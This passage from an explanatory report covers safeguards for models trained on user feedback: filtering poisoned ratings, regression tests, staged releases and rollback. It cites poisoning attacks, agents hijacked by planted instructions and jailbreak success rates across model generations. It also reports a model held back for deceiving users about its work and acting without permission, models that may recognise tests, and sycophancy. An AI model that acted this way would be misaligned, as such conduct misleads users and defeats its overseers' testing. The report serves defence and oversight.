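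This guarantee requires strong assumptions. The value of a reply must be a weighted sum of known features, and training must be able to adjust each feature independently of the others. Each person must also supply many varied ratings. One term in the bound on lost value grows with k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters, d the number of features and n the number of ratings per person. If the number of raters doubles, each person must give four times as many ratings to keep that term constant. A chatbot with millions of users who each rate a few replies has far too few ratings per person, and a cap on ratings per account could reduce that number further. The main paper contains proofs and no experiments.

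Other designs reward honesty directly. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes a rule under which honest workers gain more influence or pay over time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes, such as Bayesian truth serum, that use payments to encourage honest opinions when nobody can check the answer. Payments suit hired annotators better than chatbot users, and a few cents won't deter someone who expects to profit from a poisoned model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists strategic feedback and poisoning among the field's unsolved problems.

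A more basic problem is that strategyproof rules are poorly suited to preventing poisoning. They encourage people to report their true preferences, but an attacker may sincerely want the model to write insecure code, and the rule would treat that preference like any other. These rules also treat each account as a different person, so an attacker with 40 accounts gets 40 votes.

### Four practical choices

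The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* depends on prompts that dictate the model's reply, so a company could leave ratings of such replies out of training. This would also exclude feedback from people who paste in a text to edit or ask the model to choose between two drafts. An attacker could respond by hinting at the answer instead of spelling it out. This safeguard is still only a proposal for chatbots, but a similar one has been tested for search engines.

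People tend to click the first search result simply because it is first. The training method used by Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems*, therefore gives each click a weight:

chance of the swapped order ÷ (chance of the order shown + chance of the swapped order)

The swapped order is the same list with the clicked result and a rejected one exchanged. If the search engine was nine times as likely to produce the order it showed as the swapped one, the click gets a weight of 0.1. If both orders were equally likely, the weight is 0.5. A chatbot company could similarly compare how likely a reply was with and without the user's wording, and discount the rating if the reply was likely mainly because of that wording. This would keep more of the honest feedback than excluding the rating.

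A second safeguard is to have trusted reviewers confirm corrections that could do serious harm, such as changes to medical advice or security code. Ju and colleagues suggest letting helpful users deal with trolls, as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandals, but did not test the idea. The nearest test is Williams and colleagues' veto, in which a language model caught open encouragement of harm but missed subtler manipulation. Cai and Li point out that experts can't check every rating on a large service, and that users are often the best judges of replies to their own questions. But if 200 ratings support the same surprising claim about an obscure subject, one reviewer can check the claim once.

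Measuring satisfaction later as well as immediately addresses a different problem, which is that users come to regret some of their sincere ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that some users regretted sending messages written by Claude, which shows why later measurement could help. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight but reported no test of this in its posts on the GPT-4o update. Since flattery also brings users back, a company would do better to ask users a week later whether the advice had worked than to count their visits. However, many people won't answer, and the answers would come too late for a company that releases a checkpoint every five hours. A later survey also does little against poisoning, since an attacker can lie in the survey too.

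A company can apply a user's preferences only to that user's own version, so that false ratings harm nobody else. Wang and colleagues' simulation and Kirk and colleagues' study tested the quality of personal versions, with modest results, but neither included an attacker. Separate versions don't protect a user from flattery or from instructions that outsiders plant in files.

Gregoriadis and colleagues tested a compromise, also for search. Each user's device keeps a private history of clicks and adopts a shared update only to the extent that it explains those clicks better than the current model does. In a simulation with 100 users, 20 of them malicious, one attack cut the accuracy of an undefended system from 0.42 to 0.09, where 1 is perfect. The researchers report that their defence beat the alternatives in most settings. However, all the attacks they tested aimed to make rankings worse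 in general. A device's click history would provide no basis for rejecting an update that changed results only for subjects its owner had never searched for. The researchers also left fake-account attacks to other defences.

A chatbot should probably keep preferences such as tone and length in each user's personal version, and share factual corrections with all users after someone has checked them. A personal version shouldn't repeat a false claim just because its user gave that claim a thumbs-up.

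### When honest feedback looks false

The main objection to filters is that they can silence the people a company most needs to hear. Suppose a chatbot gives a confident but dangerous answer about a drug. Ninety-five ordinary users give it a thumbs-up, and five doctors give it a thumbs-down. A classifier trained on these ratings would predict approval, so Ju and colleagues' method would treat the doctors' ratings as suspicious. If the doctors disagreed with the majority often enough, the filter would discard all their feedback. When attackers are rare, most of the people a filter flags could be honest, as with the judge in SED.

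Cai and Li's method can make the same mistake in a less obvious way. It assumes that attentive users all prefer the stronger model equally often. But a specialist may ask questions that both models answer badly, and another user may write in a language in which the weaker model is just as good. If such a user reads every reply carefully and chooses the stronger model 60% of the time, a company that expects 74% would estimate their attentiveness at only about 0.42. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account, which should reduce this error.

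The choice of whom to exclude can change the outcome. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two datasets of human ratings. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They treat this as evidence that developers mistake noise for people's values. That may be right, but it also means that whoever sets the filter can change many of the verdicts.

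Inconsistency is a fairer reason than disagreement to give a user's feedback less weight, because a doctor who always objects to the same dangerous advice may disagree with other users but is consistent. But Cai and Li note that a live service can't easily measure consistency, since users choose their own questions and have no reason to answer the same one twice.

The safeguards differ in how much they threaten minority opinions. A cap on ratings applies regardless of opinion, so it treats the doctors like everyone else. Majority votes and medians keep the doctors' ratings in the data but give them no influence unless others agree. Trust scores based on agreement are the most dangerous, because being right about one unpopular point can reduce a person's influence on every other subject. A company that uses such scores could send unusual ratings to a reviewer instead of deleting them. The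 reviewer might find 40 accounts praising the same insecure code, or five doctors reporting the same dangerous dose.

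## How to test an update before release

To find out how user ratings have changed a model, a company has to run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results one by one. Filters can keep some false ratings out of training, but they don't show what effect the remaining ratings will have.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a new version answers 92% of test questions correctly, up from 90%. That two-point gain could consist of these changes:

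| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 86% | 4% |
| **Old version wrong** | 6% | 4% |

The update fixed 6% of the test cases and broke 4%. A case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong is called a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that are negative flips, here 4%. Half of the new version's errors are negative flips. Users may mind these more than the old errors, because they had no reason to check answers that used to be right.

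If a company publishes only the two averages, 90% and 92%, the negative flip rate could be anywhere from zero to 8%.

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, which complicates the comparison. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, two runs of the same version will show a negative flip rate of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, on average. Engineers therefore need to compare the old version with itself first, or ask both versions each question many times and look for questions where the success rate has fallen.

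In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) studied how to reduce negative flips in image classifiers. They trained the new model to imitate the old one, giving extra weight to examples the old one had classified correctly. The departure penalty in preference tuning is cruder because it keeps the new model close to the old one whether or not the old reply was good.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found negative flips in language models when developers replaced the underlying model and repeated the same task-specific training. They added a small set of weights trained for compatibility with the old version, which cut negative flips by up to 40%, for example in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Even a 40% cut would only reduce a rate of 4% to 2.4%, so a company would still have to look for the cases the update broke.

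### The October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model that free users of ChatGPT talk to. Tom's Guide, citing OpenAI's release notes, reports that the company wanted to make replies more concise and reduce excessive flattery. The new version also went to subscribers on the Go plan and people who weren't logged in. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after they have used up their GPT-6 messages.

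OpenAI published test results in an addendum to the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies each model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists the addendum, and Infobae (2026) gives these figures from it:

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
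| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average reply length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

Replies became about 12% shorter, and every health score fell. The new version also had higher rates of factual error on all six of OpenAI's measures, though OpenAI showed those rates only in a chart, without figures. If the two versions were equally accurate and the six measures were independent, all six would get worse by chance only one time in 64. The measures probably overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that, but it is unlikely to be pure chance.

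Shorter replies could raise an error rate without adding any errors. Suppose a reply makes 20 factual claims, one of them false. If the new version drops four of the true claims and keeps the false one, the share of false claims rises from 5% to 6.25%. If OpenAI instead measured the share of replies that contained an error, shorter replies should have lowered the rate, so a rise would be more worrying. Infobae doesn't report which method OpenAI used for each measure.

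The lower health scores are also unlikely to be just a side effect of shorter replies. HealthBench uses realistic conversations and scoring guides written by physicians. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, these guides cover accuracy, safety, completeness and whether the model tells people when to seek care. A shorter reply can lose marks for completeness, but OpenAI adjusted the main HealthBench score for length, presumably to avoid rewarding long replies just for covering more points. The score fell most on the harder questions, by about a sixth.

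The new version's MentalHealthBench score has a standard error of about 0.97 points. If the old version's score was equally uncertain and the two errors were independent, the 95% interval for the 3.05-point drop runs from about 0.4 to 5.7 points. The decline is probably real, but it could be small.

The 7 October version is the right comparison for judging the 29 October update, because OpenAI could have kept it. The 29 October version still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model OpenAI released in August, so someone who used free ChatGPT in September and again in November got a more accurate model. Testers also have to record exactly which versions they are comparing, because different versions can share a name. When OpenAI released the August models, it kept earlier versions with the same names in its coding and work products, and its *GPT-5.6* (2026) system card distinguishes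 them by month.

The technology site Mixed, cited by Infobae, pointed out that OpenAI's note on the update had no example conversations or comparative results for flattery. The public can therefore see how much the update reduced accuracy but not how much it reduced flattery. Neither Infobae nor Tom's Guide reports why OpenAI considered the tradeoff worthwhile or says that users' ratings prompted the update.

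### The same attacks on two generations of models

Safety results can also get worse from one release to the next. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models and their successors on the same 726 prompts. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote the prompts to obtain help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half the prompts were text only, and half combined text with an image. Annotators who didn't know which model they were judging gave 82,256 harm ratings on a five-point scale.

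The main text gives these attack success rates, which here mean the share of prompts that drew harmful content:

| Older model → newer model | Prompts with images | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 6.7% → 27.4% | 4.3% → 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | under 3% → 19–20% | under 3% → 19–20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 72% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 36% → 35.4% | 32% → 33.5% |

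These rates do not match the changes Ford and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper. For example, they say GPT's text-only rate fell by 4%, but the table shows a rise of about 22 points. They also say text-only prompts worked better against the older models, although most of the rates they quote are higher with images. In both sets of figures, the GPT and Claude models get worse overall and the Pixtral models get better, but it is unclear whether Qwen got better or worse.

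If the quoted rates are right, they limit how many negative flips there could have been. On prompts with images, GPT-5's failure rate rose by 20.7 percentage points, so it must have newly failed at least 20.7% of the prompts. Pixtral Large could have newly failed as many as 28%, even though it looks like a clear improvement over Pixtral 12B. Pixtral 12B handled 28% of these prompts safely, and all of them could be among the half that Pixtral Large failed. Counting the flips would show how many were.

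The study is weak evidence about updates made from user feedback. Each successor was a new model that may have differed in size, design and training data, and the researchers had access only through public interfaces, so they couldn't attribute a change to any particular kind of training. One group of 17 annotators judged the first generation and another group of 12 judged the second, although the statistical analysis allowed for differences between them. All the prompts were in US English, and each conversation lasted one turn.

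The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often. That probably explains part of the rise in harmful replies. It may also have made the models more useful to people with legitimate requests, but a test made up entirely of attacks can't measure that benefit. The study still gives companies good reason to rerun their old safety tests on every release, including tests that an earlier version passed easily.

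### What to put in the test set

Companies often start with the cases that users complained about. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests factual accuracy on real conversations in which users flagged an error, with identifying details removed. Such cases reflect what people ask, but they can't reveal every kind of damage. If the old version got all of them wrong, no answer can change from right to wrong, so the negative flip rate will be zero whatever else the update broke.

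A test set for an update like Luna's therefore needs cases that the old version handled well. The examples below cover the faults described in earlier sections.

| Cases | Examples | Faults they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The original complaint | A user shares a weak business plan | The model still flatters |
| Similar cases that should not change | A good business plan; a grieving user; a health question that needs a long answer | The model withholds deserved praise, turns cold or leaves out a warning |
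| Safety and sycophancy | A harmful request; an instruction hidden in a file; one question asked by users with opposite opinions | The model refuses less, obeys strangers or changes its answer to agree |
| Vulnerable users | The same question from an independent adult, a teenager and someone who depends on the chatbot | The model gives some people worse advice |
| Planted facts and code | Open questions on subjects with unusual ratings; programs that need a secure connection | The model repeats an invented claim or omits a security check |

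To check that an update has fixed the original complaint, testers need new examples as well as the conversations used in training, because a model that has learned to criticise one bad business plan may still praise the next. They also need similar cases that differ from the complaint in the one respect that matters, such as good plans, for which praise is accurate. A model that stops praising good plans has learned to be negative instead of honest.

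Safety tests should include legitimate requests as well as attacks, as the gate for SED's rules does. Tests of agents should also check whether they carry out tasks that nobody requested, because the agents that Wang and colleagues trained looked better on requested tasks while becoming easier to hijack.

Tests for vulnerable users should cover whole conversations, because a chatbot may respond well to the first message and give in after the tenth. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) system card, published on 7 October, includes tests for users under 18, tests for attacks spread over several turns, and mental health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies. Testers should repeat each conversation with the same request, changing only the information about the user. Any difference in the advice must then come from how the model treats that user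 or from chance, and repeated runs can rule out chance.

Planted facts are the hardest to test for, because testers don't know what an attacker planted. General knowledge scores are little help, since TinyMMLU results barely changed after poisoning. It is better to start with the feedback log. If 200 ratings in a month concern a jungle animal that nobody had mentioned before, testers can ask the old and new versions about it in several ways and read the answers. They should let the model answer freely instead of choosing between two statements. A planted claim on a subject that drew no unusual ratings will probably go undetected. For code, an automatic checker can search programs written by both versions for known security faults.

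Engineers also have to keep some of these cases out of training and their day-to-day adjustments. If they try 50 variants of an update and release the one with the best score, part of that score will be luck. A final set of cases used only once gives a fairer estimate.

A model may recognise that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its scores will overstate how well it behaves in use. Replaying real conversations should make tests harder to recognise, though an agent might still notice that the files or websites are fake.

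### How many cases are enough

A test that finds no failures doesn't prove that failures are impossible. If the model fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

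| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

On a service with ten million conversations a day, a failure rate of 1% would mean 100,000 failures daily. So 300 trials without a failure may be enough for a fault that annoys people, but not for one that could kill someone.

The upper limit on the failure rate is much higher for small groups. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 300 conversations will include about six with vulnerable users. Six conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in that group. Testers should therefore sample each group of concern separately. If 300 conversations with vulnerable users produced no failures, the limit for that group would fall to 1%.

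Trials also have to be independent. Three hundred prompts made by rewording 30 situations ten times each may provide little more information than 30 independent trials, for which the limit is 9.5%. Even with independent trials, the results apply only to the kind of conversation sampled. OpenAI's alignment tests of GPT-6 Sol and Luna deliberately used difficult situations, including tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, and Help Net Security notes that the failure rates don't represent typical use. Such tests are good for comparing two versions because they produce enough failures to count.

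### What A/B tests and expert testers can detect

An A/B test randomly gives real users either the current or the updated model and compares the two groups on whatever the company measures. A reliable difference between the groups must come from the update, so the test is good at detecting common changes that users notice, such as slower replies or more abandoned conversations. Prepared test cases may miss these changes because they contain only what the testers thought to include.

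But each user in a standard A/B test sees only one version, so the company can't tell how the other version would have served the same person. In the earlier example, the test would show a success rate two points higher but wouldn't reveal that 4% of cases had got worse. Breaking down the results by language, age or type of request can reveal a group that the update served worse, provided the company knows which groups to look at and has enough users in each. To find individual negative flips, the company has to run both versions on the same request.

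Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a dangerous reply occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a test of the new version with 100,000 conversations will contain about ten. If one affected user in ten complains, the company will receive about one complaint, or none if the users like the reply.

A/B tests can also mislead when an update is meant to reduce flattery. People tend to rate flattering answers more highly, so a successful update could lose the test because it flatters less. The GPT-4o update did well in an A/B test despite its flattery. Approval ratings can still help detect other damage, but a company can't use them to decide how much flattery is right.

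Expert testers can recognise harm that users don't notice and faults that no existing test measures. A doctor, for example, can see that a pleasant, plausible reply omits the symptom that should send someone to hospital. Experienced testers can also follow up a suspicious answer, which a fixed test can't do. But there are too few experts to measure how often rare failures occur. If twenty testers each held 50 conversations, together they would have only about a one in ten chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

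Experts can be more useful when they define what a good reply is, because a program can then check far more replies than they could read. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI made with more than 170 mental health experts. The experts helped the model to recognise distress and guide people to support in the real world, and OpenAI reports 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. This is a large improvement by OpenAI's own standard, but readers can't tell from a percentage reduction how many bad replies remained.

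### Who decides when the measures conflict

If a company tracks many measures, some will look worse after almost any update. With 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Blocking a release for every apparent decline would therefore stop many harmless updates. Ignoring isolated declines is also risky, because a real fault may show up in only one test. When a measure gets worse, it makes sense to repeat that test on new cases and, if the decline is confirmed, decide whether it matters.

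OpenAI has handled such declines in different ways. It released the Luna update despite the lower health scores and higher error rates. According to a statement quoted by thezvi, it changed which high-risk requests GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol refuse after tests showed the models had become easier to trick into harmful replies. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra. am730's *新一代AI模型「欺騙」傾向過高 OpenAI煞停發布*, a Hong Kong newspaper's account of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says the safety staff found that the model did not meet the conditions for release. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said it was more likely to deceive users about its work and to carry out tasks without their permission.

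How much accuracy to give up for less flattery is a judgement about what matters to users, so testing can't settle it. Suppose that, in every 1,000 replies, an update removes 200 flattering ones and adds five factual errors. Most people would probably accept this if the errors were about film release dates, but not if they were about drug doses. A single total score would be the same in both cases unless someone had decided in advance to give drug errors more weight.

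Users disagree about how long replies should be. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes people who dislike GPT-6's habit of summarising too much, while other users find long replies tiresome. Complaints on Reddit come only from people who care enough to post, so they don't show what most users want. If the disagreement is only about style, a company can let each user choose. That doesn't work for accuracy, because no user would sensibly choose more false medical claims, and the Luna update changed both the length and accuracy of replies on the free plan.

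The company also has an interest in the outcome. Tom's Guide reports that Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had concealed features that made ChatGPT flattering to keep people using it. The article doesn't show that the lawsuit influenced the Luna update, but legal pressure over one fault could lead any company to accept too much damage to a model's other behaviour. Commercial pressure more often has the opposite effect, encouraging companies to release whatever users like.

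A company can reduce both pressures by setting its limits before it sees the results. It might allow style scores to fall a little in exchange for accuracy, but block any update that makes advice about health or suicide measurably worse. People with relevant expertise should set the limits, and someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should have the power to enforce them. If the product team wants an exception, it should explain in writing which users will be worse off and why the benefit is worth it. For the Luna update, the team would have to explain why free users should accept weaker answers to difficult health questions in return for shorter and less flattering replies.

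## How to release an update in stages and undo it

Some faults will get past even a good set of tests. A company can limit the damage with a staged release, in which a small share of users get the update first and others follow only if the results are acceptable. It also has to keep the earlier checkpoint ready to serve so it can undo the update.

### Choosing the stages and the limits

A cautious company might give an update to 1% of users for two days, to 10% for a week, to half for another week, and then to everyone. It should pick the users at random, because volunteers tend to be enthusiasts. Each person should keep the same version throughout, because the company can't learn how a week with one version affects people if they switch between versions.

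Before the first stage, engineers should write down the results that would stop the release. Suppose the old version gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 conversations, and the company wants to catch an update that doubles this rate. If 1% of users hold 100,000 conversations a day, an update that leaves the rate unchanged would produce about 10 dangerous replies a day among them, and one that doubles it would produce about 20, though both counts would vary by chance.

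| Stopping rule | Chance of stopping a harmless update | Chance of stopping the harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or more dangerous replies in one day | 1.4% | 70% |
| 30 or more in two days | 2% | 96% |

The harmful update would cause about 20 extra dangerous replies over the two days, compared with about 2,000 if everyone received it at once.

These figures assume that the company recognises every dangerous reply. Complaints alone would be too few to tell the two updates apart, so an automatic judge or a human reviewer needs to check a sample of conversations during each stage.

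A company can set limits only on what it measures, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery when it released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on 26 April, the day after the rollout finished, that chief executive Sam Altman had admitted the model "glazes too much" (flatters people) and promised a fix. The full rollback began on 28 April. A written limit on flattering replies might have stopped the release sooner.

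### Harms that pass every stage

A staged release that reaches everyone within three weeks can't reveal a harm that takes three months to appear. In the software projects that He and colleagues studied, a staged release of Cursor over one month would have looked like a success, because the problems caused by more complex code came later. A chatbot update that made users more dependent could look even better, because dependent users come back more often.

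To detect effects that appear slowly, a company can leave a random 1% of users on the old version for six months after everyone else has moved. If the two groups increasingly differ, that is evidence of a slow effect. But those users miss the update's improvements, and the company must keep the old version running.

Harm to a small group can be hard to detect in the total number of complaints. Suppose the update is bad for people recovering from an addiction, who make up 0.5% of users. If the first stage has 100,000 users, 500 of them belong to this group, and a rise in the share who complain from 2% to 6% adds only 20 complaints. If about 1% of all users complain even without the update, the company will get about 1,000 complaints from the users with the new version and 1,000 from an equally large comparison group. Chance alone will typically make those totals differ by about 45, which is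 more than the 20 complaints the update added.

By the time half the users have the update, the company could detect the fault in its total complaints, since chance would explain a difference of only roughly 320. But the update will already have caused about 1,000 extra complaints. A separate limit for users recovering from an addiction would reveal the fault in the first stage, when their complaints rose from 10 to 30. The company would have to know who these users are, though, and many would rightly not want it to.

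### When updates outpace the discovery of faults

A two-day first stage doesn't fit into Cursor's five-hour cycle. The company would have to test about ten checkpoints at once, each on its own small group of users, or watch each one only briefly. Jackson and colleagues describe automatic tests before each deployment and monitoring afterwards, but they don't describe expanding a release gradually.

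Releasing updates quickly also makes a fault harder to trace. If engineers discover a fault 72 hours after it entered the model, Cursor could have released about 14 more checkpoints on top of the faulty one, leaving 15 that might have introduced it. If every checkpoint has been saved, engineers can test one in the middle. If that checkpoint shows the fault, the fault entered there or earlier. Otherwise, it entered later. Each test halves the number of checkpoints left to check, so four tests are enough.

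This search works only if the fault appeared at one point and then stayed. In the agent that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained, most of the shift to obeying planted instructions happened between two saved checkpoints, so engineers could probably have found it. A drift such as Composer's move away from editing may not come from any single update. Engineers then have to decide how much drift they can tolerate and go back to a checkpoint from before it reached that level.

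### Ways to repair a released model

| Repair | What the company keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the last good checkpoint | Everything learned before the fault | It loses every later improvement |
| Retrain from that checkpoint without the suspect feedback | Many later improvements | Somebody has to identify the suspect feedback |
| Add a further correction | All later improvements | The correction can miss part of the fault or cause another |

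Returning to an earlier checkpoint is the most predictable repair because people have already used that version, but it takes time. OpenAI's 2025 rollback took about a day and, according to Altman's posts as reported by The Decoder, reached free users before paying ones. The Decoder also notes that one of OpenAI's services for software developers always pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. Developers who build on such a service automatically receive both a bad update and its rollback. Those who choose a fixed version avoid both, but have to install any fix themselves.

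Rolling back to an old checkpoint removes the fault that engineers have just found, but it also brings back the faults that the update fixed. In the earlier example of an update that fixed 6% of test cases and broke 4%, a rollback repairs the 4% and breaks the 6% again. If those 6% include a security weakness, attackers may already know how to exploit it. The company should therefore run its current tests on the old checkpoint before an emergency requires a rollback.

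Retraining without the suspect feedback can preserve later improvements, but frequent updates make this difficult. Cursor's method requires feedback on the current model's actions. If Cursor went back to the checkpoint from three days ago, the feedback collected since then would be about other versions' actions, so Cursor would probably have to collect much of it again. A company that stores ratings and tunes a fresh model on them every few months can leave out the suspect ratings and repeat the run.

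The quickest correction is to change the system prompt. According to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin objected that training had put the flattery into the weights, so a prompt could not simply switch it off. OpenAI's experience fits this view, since it tried a new prompt first, which helped, but still had to withdraw the model. More training can correct the weights themselves, but it can also change other behaviour. When a fault is serious, it makes sense to change the prompt at once, restore an earlier checkpoint the same day, and take longer over retraining.

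### Removing what a model learned from poisoned data

Deleting a false rating from the company's database does not change a model that has already learned from it. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular examples without repeating the whole training run. Simply subtracting the change a bad example made to the weights does not properly remove its influence, because the example also affected the updates that came after it.

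Subtracting a bad update can overshoot if the model has since trained on other examples. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway to each example's target. A poisoned example with a target of 10 raises the weight to 5, and an honest example with a target of 0 then lowers it to 2.5. If engineers subtract the 5 that the poisoned example added, the weight becomes −2.5, but without the poisoned example it would have stayed at 0. The subtraction overshoots because the honest example had already undone half the damage.

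A real model has billions of weights and is trained over thousands of steps, and nobody can work out exactly how each step would have differed without a given example. The dependable way to remove an example is to restore a checkpoint saved before training used it, then train again from there without the example. This takes much less compute if checkpoints are saved often, because fewer steps have to be repeated.

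Training against the bad behaviour is even cheaper but may leave some of it behind. Souly and colleagues weakened their attack on GPT-3.5-turbo this way but did not eliminate it, even though they knew exactly what they had planted. A company usually doesn't know this. It also can't count on ordinary training on clean data to erase the effect, because the effect did not fade reliably in their experiments.

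Retraining from an old checkpoint can also fail if some of the poisoned data stays in. The best filter in Ju and colleagues' tests caught 83% of the examples from ordinary trolls. At that rate, a filter would miss 68 of 400 poisoned examples, and Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 for their attack on GPT-3.5-turbo. Their attacker wrote the training text directly, so an attacker using false ratings would probably need more of them. Still, removing most of the poisoned data may leave much of its effect, so the company needs to test the retrained model for the planted behaviour.

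### What old weights leave in place

Even a perfect rollback changes only the weights. The causes and consequences of the fault can remain elsewhere.

| What remains | How it can do further harm | Records needed to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned ratings in the training store | The next update learns from them | The account, time and model version for each rating, and every update that used it |
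| A reward model fitted to those ratings | It gives bad replies high scores in later training | The ratings that went into each reward model |
| Stored lessons and memories | The agent reads them whatever its weights are | The episodes behind each lesson, and every copy or merged version |
| Text written by the faulty version | Later models train on it | The version that wrote each piece of training text |
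| Actions already taken | An outsider keeps access, or insecure code stays in use | Each action, the version that took it and what the user had asked for |

Engineers have to trace these records forward from the original fault. A false rating may have influenced a reward model, which shaped a checkpoint, whose replies somebody later put into another model's training data. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models spread to later models partly through such reused replies, so rolling back the model that first acquired it would not have removed it from GPT-5.5.

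Stored lessons need particular care because, as Wu and colleagues found, agents' own copies can keep spreading a malicious skill after somebody deletes the original. Merged lessons are also hard to undo. If a system has combined a bad lesson with two good ones, deleting the bad source leaves the combined rule unchanged, and deleting the combined rule loses the good advice. The system needs the original episodes so that it can rewrite the rule without the bad lesson.

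Even a complete record doesn't let a company undo every action. If an agent added an outsider to a private channel, the company can remove that person but can't undo what they have already read. It can still tell the user what happened and when, which may be enough for the user to change a password or repair a program. Cursor's tool for tracing finished code back to a request might help find programs written by a faulty checkpoint.

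Keeping these records reduces privacy because it links people to their conversations for as long as the company might need to trace a fault. A company could store account codes separately from the text and delete the link between them after a fixed period, but nobody could then trace a fault older than that period.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

An old model can be hard to withdraw because some users want to keep it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after strong protests, and some people had grown attached to the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI continued to serve GPT-5 as well, so this was not a rollback.

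OpenAI (2026) gives two reasons for the reversal. Some subscribers said they needed more time to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas, and they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company says this feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone and adjust traits such as warmth and enthusiasm.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said the new settings were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. On a service with 500 million users, that would be 500,000 people. The percentage may also understate demand among users who could choose the model. If OpenAI counted free users in the total and 5% of all users were subscribers, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

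OpenAI retired GPT-4o in stages. According to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations could use GPT-4o in the custom chatbots they had built until 3 April, and software developers could still access it afterwards. OpenAI moved people's old conversations to newer models. According to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, OpenAI now offers organisations some older models for a limited transition period.

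The two reasons for restoring GPT-4o deserve different responses. People whose work depends on a model need notice and a period when both versions are available. It is harder to act on requests from people attached to GPT-4o's manner, because the model was known for trying to please people and these requests can reflect the same preference that distorts thumbs-up ratings. A company could reduce the conflict by announcing an end date when it releases a model and by offering harmless differences in tone as settings. It also needs to decide beforehand which faults would justify withdrawing a version however much people like it, because the decision will be hardest to explain when people are protesting.

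### Rules that settle future changes in advance

Where the law requires an assessment before a product goes on sale, regulators must decide whether each update needs a new one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers settle much of this in advance with a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. FDA staff review the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application for each.

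For example, a plan might let a company retrain skin-cancer software on images from new cameras, as long as the software's accuracy on a fixed test set stays above a stated level. That plan would not cover adding advice on treatment. The FDA first published final guidance on such plans in December 2024, and the National Law Review dates the current version to 18 August 2025.

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar exception for high-risk systems. *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Under *Recital 128*, a modification is substantial if it may affect compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. A system that continues to learn after release needs no new assessment for changes that its provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment.

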